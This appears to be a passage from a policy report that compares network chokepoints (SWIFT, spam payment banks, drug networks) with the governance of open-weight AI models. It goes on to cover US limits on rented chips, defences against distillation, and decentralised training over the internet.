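Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Banks join because other banks are already there, and a bank that left on its own would lose its easiest way to reach them. Exclusion therefore harms a bank, and the hub keeps its position for a long time.

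A state can gain power from a central hub only if it has legal or physical control over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needs European cooperation to use it. Farrell and Newman argue that the allies can use SWIFT both to watch others and to exclude them, as long as the allies agree. The United States needs no ally's consent to make its large internet companies hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. European privacy law limits how much European governments can watch.

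Farrell and Newman do not expect their theory to apply to goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. A downloadable model is closer to such a good than to SWIFT. Many developers moved from Llama to Qwen, and they could keep working without waiting for anyone else to move.

Even in banking, fear of depending on a hub can lead others to build a rival. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system and hoped other banks would adopt it. European banks and its American competitors worried about relying on it, so a group of them built SWIFT instead. They could do this because Citibank's system had not yet become the standard.

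### Why banks were the weak point in spam

Some of the best evidence that pressure on a few firms can work comes from the trade in goods advertised by spam. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They followed the links to shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and placed orders to see which firms took part in each sale.

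One order for pills involved a Russian domain registrar, a name server in China, a web server in Brazil, a payment page hosted in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in India. But the researchers found only 13 banks across the 76 purchases for which they obtained bank details. When they weighted the results by the amount of spam for each shop, three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the advertised goods. This estimate assumes that every shop in the same sales programme used the same bank, which was true of all but two of the cases they checked.

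Domain registration and hosting were also concentrated. A single registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains, and 100 internet addresses hosted the shops behind more than 80 per cent of the spam. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar and a new server as little as $30 a month, so a count of ties would have been misleading in making both look like good targets. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, required days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept such a customer.

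Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that was not already on the list, so the sellers evidently had few alternatives.

Card companies and brand owners soon tested the idea. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk online sales and raised its fines. Brand owners made undercover purchases and reported them to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and demanded that it act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years. Each time a merchant account fell out of use, they recorded what happened to their next order from the same programme.

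| Next order after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another. The table is much weaker evidence that complaints stopped sales, because the difference between 18 and 21 per cent means little with only 48 accounts. But moving was expensive, because banks commonly held back 10 per cent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced out could lose all the money held back, in many cases more than $1 million.

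Pirated software suffered far more than the table suggests. One large software maker complained about every programme and then about each new bank account they opened, so any bank that took them on could expect trouble. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later reported that all the programmes had closed.

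The software maker probably does not deserve all the credit, because a banking crisis hit Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had processed these sales, at about the same time. McCoy and colleagues also report that the campaign worked less well against online pharmacies, because they made more money and faced less thorough complaints. Over the two years, fourteen of these pharmacies held orders until they had telephoned the buyer, which made undercover purchases slower and more expensive.

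The campaign needed a bottleneck and someone with authority over it. Most of the important banks were outside the United States, in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, where selling these goods was not clearly illegal. Visa and MasterCard could still act because the banks needed their networks and had agreed to their rules. The card networks could also see which bank handled the payment for a purchase, which a foreign court would have struggled to discover.

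### Drug networks that recovered

Drug networks have hubs too, but their members can often find new partners. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) used Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 that recorded people's contacts and their roles, such as trader, driver or financier. Most people had few contacts and a few had many, the kind of pattern that makes Albert and colleagues' artificial networks so vulnerable.

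The researchers then built a simulation in which each person weighed the costs and benefits of crime and decided whether to take part and whom to work with. They adjusted it until it produced networks like those in the police data. People could form new ties only with contacts and contacts of contacts. Halfway through each run, the simulated police intervened, for example by arresting certain members to isolate them.

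In simulations, arresting the members with the highest betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime, but the reduction did not last. Other interventions left crime higher than before, and crime rose or fell by as much as 50 per cent from its starting level. Some networks also became sparser and harder for police to see while their members committed more crime. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the result as smaller, more organised groups.

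*The Paradox of Intervention* also summarises an older simulation by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), who studied Dutch cannabis networks. When they removed someone, that person's former partners looked for a replacement among people they could reach through their contacts. The average route between members then became shorter. The same can happen in the seven-person network if C and E start dealing with each other directly after D leaves. The average distance between the six remaining people falls from 2.4 steps to 1.8, because routes between the two sides no longer pass through D.

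A shorter route lets people coordinate faster, though it may also expose them. The intervention has left the network with different weaknesses. If police later catch C, for example, they will now be one step from E.

Both Dutch studies are simulations, and their results depend on the rules they use for finding partners. Van Elteren and colleagues matched their model to the observed network's shape, which does not establish that real offenders respond to arrests as the model predicts. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* reports a similar pattern for a simulated street gang. Removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage, but in the long run the gang became more tightly connected.

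Evidence from a real case is less discouraging for the police. Berlusconi (2021) studied a drug-trafficking network before and after police arrested its key player. After the arrest, the remaining members communicated less, relied more on go-betweens and moved fewer consignments, but kept the business going for another year, until police arrested most of them.

How easily a member can be replaced also depends on their role. Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016) summarises a Dutch study that traced the steps of cannabis growing and examined who could fill each role. The study found that some well-connected roles were common and easy to refill, and identified coordinators, specialists and owners of shops that sell growing equipment as better targets. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, gives the example of a drug organisation's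 chemist, whose loss can do serious damage even if few routes between other members pass through that person.

### One centre and a hundred copies

In the spam and drug cases, people at least needed something from the centre continually, as a shop needs its bank for every sale. But someone who has downloaded a model may never need its developer again.

Suppose 100 people can contact each other only through one server. If it shuts down, all 4,950 pairs of people lose contact at once.

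Now suppose the same 100 people have each downloaded a base model from one page on Hugging Face. A drawing of this network looks the same, with one node in the middle and 100 around it. But if Hugging Face deletes the page, all 100 copies still work. A 101st person would have to look elsewhere for the model, but up to 100 people could supply a copy.

Betweenness gives some warning of this if the arrows run only from parent to child. Nothing lies upstream of the original model, so no route can pass through it, and its betweenness is zero despite its 100 ties. The message server also has 100 ties, but its betweenness is 4,950. Rankings of the most popular parent models count only ties, so they don't show whether a model is a source or a go-between.

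If the 100 people rented the model from one inference provider instead, closing that provider would stop all of them the same day. They could resume when another company offered the model.

### When the network view fails

The case for central control rests on several assumptions about the network, and the examples show what happens when each is false.

Removing a member does lasting damage only if replacements are scarce. Spam sellers could replace a web server within a day but might spend weeks looking for a bank. Drug traffickers can replace a trader more easily than a chemist. Even the developer of a leading base model is replaceable, as the move from Llama to Qwen shows.

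Removing central members also works only if people cannot simply copy what passes along the ties. A bank processes each payment separately and can refuse the next one, but nobody can withhold a model from someone who already has its weights.

Removing a central member may also fail to split a network because of ties nobody has recorded. In the seven-person network, if A and F also talk through a channel unknown to the police, removing D separates no one. Lambiotte (2025) notes that surveillance of large covert organisations often misses critical communications, and that records of small ones may be lost through corruption or poor judgement. Maps of open-weight models have similar gaps, so a regulator relying on them could focus on hobbyists who fill in their tags and miss a company like Cursor.

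Even a complete record may not show who still depends on whom. A tag that names a parent model records where the weights came from, but not whether the derivative's maker still needs anything from the parent's developer, such as updates, hosting or a commercial licence. A contract for next year's chips does record a continuing need, so a map that draws both relationships as the same kind of line hides this difference.

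Finally, the organisation at the centre may be unable to act. Visa knew which banks processed the suspect sales, and its rules allowed it to fine them. A repackager such as lmstudio-community has no comparable way to see what people do with the models they download, and no contract that lets it inspect their computers. A government can order such a group to stop distributing a model, but cannot use the group to supervise people who already have one.

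### Raising costs for most people

A measure can still be worthwhile if it doesn't stop everyone. VDOS was a service that people paid to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Researchers and law enforcement disrupted its access to PayPal, and it turned to Bitcoin. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examined its leaked customer database for July 2014 to July 2016 and found that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, even though the service was still available and anyone could obtain Bitcoin.

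Sellers may give up for similar reasons. Slides by Savage (2013), a co-author of both spam studies, put the profit of a spam-advertised sales programme at 16.3 per cent of revenue. If costs rose by a fifth and prices stayed the same, that profit would be gone. Card processors have since put pressure on Civitai, a repository for image models, which also needs to take payments. The argument applies less well to people who make derivatives for free, because they have no profit to lose, although extra work and inconvenience may deter some of them.

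When the authorities can reach only a small part of a network, central members may not be the best targets. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 transactions among 7,295 users. Removing central members worked well on a large scale, but on a small scale it deterred fewer buyers and less trade than removing many poorly connected members or flooding the market with misleading signals.

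The effect of a partial barrier depends on how the harm is spread among users. If a barrier stops 800 of the 1,000 people who would use a model to make abusive images, the harm falls by 80 per cent, provided that all 1,000 would have made about the same number. It hardly falls at all if ten people would have made nearly all the images and are determined enough to get past the barrier.

The calculation changes again when a single success would be a disaster, as with a biological weapon. If n people try independently and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

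1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and cutting their number to 200 still leaves a chance of about 87 per cent. If each has only a 0.01 per cent chance, the same cut reduces the overall risk from 9.5 per cent to 2 per cent. Both examples assume that the people who give up are as capable as those who continue. If the most capable are also the most determined, the barrier reduces the risk by less.

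A barrier can also make the remaining users harder to watch. When an inference provider bans a customer, it can no longer see that person's requests, and the person may go on to run the model at home. Stopping many casual users may well justify that loss when the abuse is common and less serious. But if the misuse is rare and very dangerous, investigators may prefer to keep a suspect on a service where they can monitor the activity, at least until they know who the suspect is.

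## Cutting Chinese developers off from rented chips and closed models

Developers of base models need thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months each time they make a new model, much as sellers of spam-advertised pills needed a bank for every sale. In autumn 2026 the US government restricted the chips that Chinese developers could rent abroad. At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to stop Chinese developers from training on their closed models' answers. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, faced both measures. So did Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

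### Why chips are a point of leverage

Nvidia designs most of the chips that large training runs need and depends on TSMC to manufacture them, so the US government can influence much of the world's supply through a handful of firms. Nvidia can also set its own terms. In early November 2026 it told data-centre operators abroad that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

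Chips are also physical objects that someone has to ship, house, power and cool, and they leave traces. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* retells a Bloomberg report about a Shanghai company that pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, among Nvidia's most advanced, as security for a $14 million loan. Shipping such chips to China requires a US licence. The company had put the rack's serial number on its loan application, and Bloomberg obtained the document.

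The same case shows that physical control is imperfect, since the rack reached Shanghai. But a training run on ten thousand chips would need about 140 racks of that size, and smuggled hardware is expensive. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

Finally, a chip can do only one job at a time, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same model file. A training run as large as China's biggest takes up nearly 600,000 days of H100 time that nobody else can use. A developer that loses its chips keeps every model it has already made but will struggle to make the next one.

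### Why Chinese companies rent abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, that wording did not expressly cover a Chinese company using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

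A Chinese company's subsidiary abroad could still rent advanced chips, but exporters needed a licence to supply it with chips of its own. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this requirement applied to such subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained the use of more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a contract between its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, and the British data-centre company Nscale. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

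ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. They supplied about a third of the computing power that could train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. These estimates are sensitive to the method used. ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third in April, then lowered it after building a new model of Chinese computing power. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six leading models.

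Buying chips directly helped Chinese developers little. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia then shipped limited quantities of its older H200 chip but had stopped by 20 November, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*.

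### Who needs a licence

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was meant to end the rentals. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies a "significant volume of computing power". These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

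The seller of the chips, not the Chinese customer, must apply for the licence. A data centre operator that starts renting to a Chinese company after its chips have arrived must first get a licence too, even if it took no part in the original sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that US export law still applies to these chips abroad, even after someone builds them into a foreign-made server. Washington uses this rule to claim authority over data centres in countries such as Norway and Malaysia.

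The rule's text makes the requirements effective on publication, which was 19 November 2026. Tom's Hardware says they take effect after 90 days, but that period is for data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to the listed companies. To continue, those data centres must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. BIS confirmed the date in guidance on 1 December, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

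Under the rule, an operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat resembles Visa's leverage over the banks that served spammers, because a growing data centre needs Nvidia's next chips as much as those banks needed the card networks. The threat is much weaker against an operator that is content with the chips it has.

BIS also expects sellers to find out who will use the chips. They must ask how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and keep records of the answers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by failing to ask. If a data centre will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller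 can resolve the doubt. Even a seller that needs no licence must warn the buyer that renting the chips to a listed company later would require one.

The rule covers Chinese companies even when they get access through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it also covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company. A data centre may therefore have to learn about its customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information.

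An exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It could cover some of what ByteDance rents, but it excludes tools that incorporate generative models and would be little use to Moonshot or Zhipu. A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced AI chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

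### What 330 chips can do

The rule applies above 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). For a single chip,

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers it works on

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million equals roughly 760 H100s. VOA gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is also right, because a newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway were about six times the limit.

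If each of the 330 chips performed 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest Chinese training run would take

2×10²⁵ / (330 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5×10⁸ seconds, or about 4.8 years

The small fine-tuning job of 4.2×10¹⁸ FLOP would take about half a minute, less time than it takes to set up.

That speed is realistic for an H100 but low for a B200. If B200s also sustain 40 per cent of their peak, 330 of them would finish the large run in about 2.1 years, the same time as 760 H100s. The table gives estimates at both speeds for the training runs discussed earlier.

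| Training run | FLOP | 330 chips at 4×10¹⁴ per second | 330 B200s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese base models | 2×10²⁵ | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Kimi K2, base model | 3.0×10²⁴ | 9 months | 4 months |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, base model | 5.4×10²³ | 47 days | 21 days |
| Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 7.7×10²⁰ | 1.6 hours | 43 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model | 4.2×10¹⁸ | 32 seconds | 14 seconds |

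Even two years is far too long for a company that releases a major model every six months. To finish the largest run in two months, a developer would need about thirteen times the threshold. But a developer could finish the final run for Kimi K2, a leading open model in 2025, in four months without exceeding the limit. The rule therefore hinders the largest new models most and does not hinder people who modify existing ones.

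### Ways around the rule

A developer could rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds sites together only if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Twenty unlinked sites with 300 chips each would provide 6,000 chips. The developer could not easily use them for one large run without the methods for pooling distant computers, but could use them for hundreds of small experiments. This would help Moonshot considerably, since experiments and other work outside the final run take up most of a developer's computing budget.

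Another gap is that the rule, as ChinaTalk reads it, doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point.

Ownership is hard to check as well. Nscale's largest customer was a Singapore company whose Chinese parent did not appear by name in the filings. An operator that wants the business has little reason to investigate thoroughly, although the presumption of knowledge gives its supplier a reason to insist that it do so.

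Better tracking of chips would help against smuggling, but much less against renting. Nvidia plans to verify the location of chips at cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Location checks that precise can show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not who is using a chip that has stayed in Malaysia.

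The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. BIS now says its 2023 rule already barred these rentals, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

Enforcement is the biggest uncertainty. BIS will decide each application case by case, and ChinaTalk found no stated criteria, so the rule could amount to a near-ban or a formality. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of smuggling allegations, on a US trade blacklist. According to VOA, Bessent said the decision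 belonged to Commerce.

### Learning from a closed model

A developer can distil a closed model without seeing its weights by sending many questions through the API, saving the answers and fine-tuning its own model to give similar ones. The most useful answers include the reasoning the closed model writes out before its final answer, because the developer's model can then also learn how to approach a problem. Providers therefore try to hide much of this reasoning.

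The provider is well placed to notice copying because it receives every question and knows which account sent it, when, and how the customer paid. Copying on an industrial scale is likely to involve many heavily used accounts sending similar requests on a wide range of subjects. But the provider cannot see what happens to the answers, and a company testing its product or a researcher running a benchmark may send much the same traffic. The provider may also learn little about who is behind a request that comes through a reseller.

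In September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had blocked an effort to obtain its models' protected reasoning and had traced part of the effort to people with ties to Moonshot. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. VOA reports all three statements.

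The statements could all be true, because people at Moonshot could have collected answers from a closed model and used little or nothing from them in K3. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the American companies hold the logs, Moonshot holds the training data, and distillation does not make the two models' weights resemble each other. Each side also has a commercial interest in its own account. The allegations prompted talk of sanctions against the Chinese developers, but the US government had imposed none by mid-October.

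### Making distillation harder

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the defences Anthropic announced in October. Users can no longer alter conversation history in ways that expose the model's reasoning, and older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage detector looks for bulk copying. When Anthropic suspects an account, it can lower its usage limits, ban it, or charge for malicious requests that return nothing useful.

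Anthropic said that these measures cut the amount of reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The two ends of that range would have very different effects. Suppose a developer wants 4 billion tokens, the amount Epoch AI gives for distilling DeepSeek-R1, and could collect 1 billion a day before the measures, so that it would have finished in four days. A 90 per cent cut would extend that to 40 days, which it could tolerate, and a 99 per cent cut would extend it to 400 days, by which time the model supplying the answers would be outdated.

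The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic put the detector's false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, but among a million honest customers that could still mean up to a thousand wrongly suspected. The company acknowledged that it had lost revenue and might disrupt legitimate users.

A developer that Anthropic shuts out can try another provider. Anthropic made this point when it urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, arguing that patchy protection would only move the copying to less protected services. Developers can also use open-weight models, such as the Kimi K2.5 that Thinking Machines used, to generate as many answers as their hardware allows. Answers from a weaker model are probably less useful for training, but no provider can cut off access to a model that developers run themselves.

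Bans also come too late for answers that a developer has already saved and can use again.

### Two measures that act at different stages

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the defences against distillation and the limits on rented chips would slow different parts of a developer's work. Pretraining, the long first run that produces a base model, needs enormous computing power. Data from other models is most useful in post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks. Chan therefore expects the defences against distillation to affect some Chinese developers sooner, by slowing the smaller releases between flagships. The chip rule should matter more for the flagships.

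The table supports this view. A developer could distil R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model in less than two hours without exceeding the chip limit, so the rule hardly affects work of that size. Defences against distillation also do not prevent anyone from pretraining on web text.

The division is less clear when post-training is a large job, as it was for Cursor's Composer 2. A Chinese developer doing the same would need many chips at both stages.

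Developers also need chips to run their models for customers, and the rule counts that use too. An open-weight developer has an advantage over a closed one because hosts in other countries can serve its published models on their own chips. Moonshot earns less when they do, but it can keep more of its hardware for training.

### What had happened by early December

The clearest early effect was in the market for chips. Kasanmascheff relays reports that sellers had offered thousands of B300 chips since BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and that two people familiar with the offers thought the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. One seller said the rule was the reason. Some Asian data-centre operators were looking for American customers to take capacity they had intended to rent to Chinese companies. Suppliers were making these changes three months before the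 deadline for existing services. It is not known how many chips Chinese developers had lost.

VOA cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule after being expected that month. One unnamed source said the new US restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule is unlikely to have caused all of the delay up to that point, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres that already served Zhipu could continue until February while they sought a licence. Some may have pulled out early, or cut back because of Nvidia's 51 per cent quota. The defences against distillation or ordinary technical problems could also have slowed Zhipu's post-training. Nobody has published evidence that separates these causes.

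For Moonshot there was only a forecast, from a person familiar with its operations, that the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to computing power abroad. That is a worst case, since BIS may grant some licences and Moonshot may find chips elsewhere. ChinaTalk predicts that the rule will add six months to the American lead, but this depends on the Commerce Department enforcing it.

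### Huawei's chips as a substitute

The delays will be shorter if Chinese developers can train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily than others on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Zhipu may therefore find it easier than Moonshot to do without rented chips, even though people have so far noticed only Zhipu's delay.

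In theory, China has enough computing power for a few very large training runs. The Huawei Horinger data centre has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. If a developer could use all of it as efficiently as Nvidia chips, it could complete a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP in about a week. But a centre that size is also needed for other work, and Triolo said that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training.

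Long training runs also require reliability. Thousands of chips work in step, and when one fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from the last saved copy. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours. A developer that needs 20,000 slower chips to do the same work would have a failure about every two hours, even if each chip were just as reliable. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs at close to Western performance. Chan said the real test would be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

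The November rule also makes it harder to manufacture substitutes outside China. ChinaTalk explains that foundries and packaging firms could previously clear some advanced chips for Chinese designers through self-certification, and that BIS has closed this route.

Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. But developers that move to Chinese hardware will be less vulnerable to the next American restriction, much as the banks that built SWIFT no longer had to depend on Citibank. The United States may be able to use this leverage for only a few years before its own pressure helps create a rival supplier.

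## Training a model over the internet

Governments can control chips more easily when a large training run needs a large building. Since 2024, a few start-ups have trained language models without one, using computers in different places that exchange data over ordinary internet connections. The start-ups owned some of the computers, and outsiders provided the others as volunteers or in the hope of payment. This is the rarest of the three kinds of dispersal, and the models trained this way are still small compared with those of the leading developers.

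### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A large training run usually keeps many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. At every step, each group processes different text and calculates how its copy should change to predict that text better. The groups then exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and each applies the average to its copy. This keeps the copies identical, but the faster groups have to wait for the slowest one at every step.

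The gradients take up about as much space as the model itself. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that a training step in a data centre can take less than a second because the links carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Over a home connection, exchanging the gradients once would take tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out a more extreme case. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, the exchange at each step would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

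### Averaging every 500 steps

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for perhaps several hundred steps. It then compares its weights with those it started from. The sites exchange only these differences, average them and add the average to the shared starting copy:

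new weights = old weights + α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here Δ₁ is the change at the first site, n is the number of sites, and α sets how far the shared model moves in each round. DiLoCo itself also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. All the sites then start the next round from the new weights.

A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending that once over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes about 27 minutes, and a training run might have 100,000 steps.

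| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data each site sends | 2,000 terabytes | 4 terabytes |
| Time spent sending | about 5 years | under 4 days |

Each site must also receive data from the others, which adds to both columns but leaves the 500-fold saving unchanged. DiLoCo lets a developer use chips that are far apart, but the amount of computation stays the same, so the developer still needs as many chips.

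Training a model across many sites takes somewhat more compute than training it at one. While the sites work separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging several good changes can give a worse result than any one of them. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised one, although nobody has tested it at close to that size.

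Developers can also send less data in each exchange. In Covenant-72B, a run described below, each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded them heavily and saved the remainder for a later exchange. This cut the data 146-fold. The sites trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged changes for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time training.

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The start-up Pluralis Research instead divides the model's layers into stages and gives each machine one stage. Text passes through the stages in order, and the corrections pass back through them in reverse. The machines must therefore send each other the results of every stage, about 671 megabits at a time for an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Pluralis built the model so that these results could be compressed to a hundredth of their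 size.

### Which runs really used the internet

INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect described in December 2024, was the first well-known model trained over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips on different continents. Prime Intellect had to approve each participant. The groups exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps, after about 38 minutes of work, and each exchange took about eight minutes.

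The next two models in the series did not repeat this. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. More than 800 machines produced the attempts. This work suits slow connections because a machine can continue for a while with a slightly outdated copy of the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though pooling the machines may not be the cause. Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same type, in a centralised setting.

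Nous Research, a start-up, trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on the computers of approved participants. The first version was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2 per cent on the MMLU test, which is no better than guessing, since each question has four choices.

The largest run with published details is Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model has 72 billion parameters, was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent. Covenant-72B was therefore about as good as a leading open-weight model from 2023.

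Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few hobbyists own, could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 at a time, so the run typically combined something like 160 chips. That is about half the number that the American chip rule lets a Chinese company rent from one data centre without a licence.

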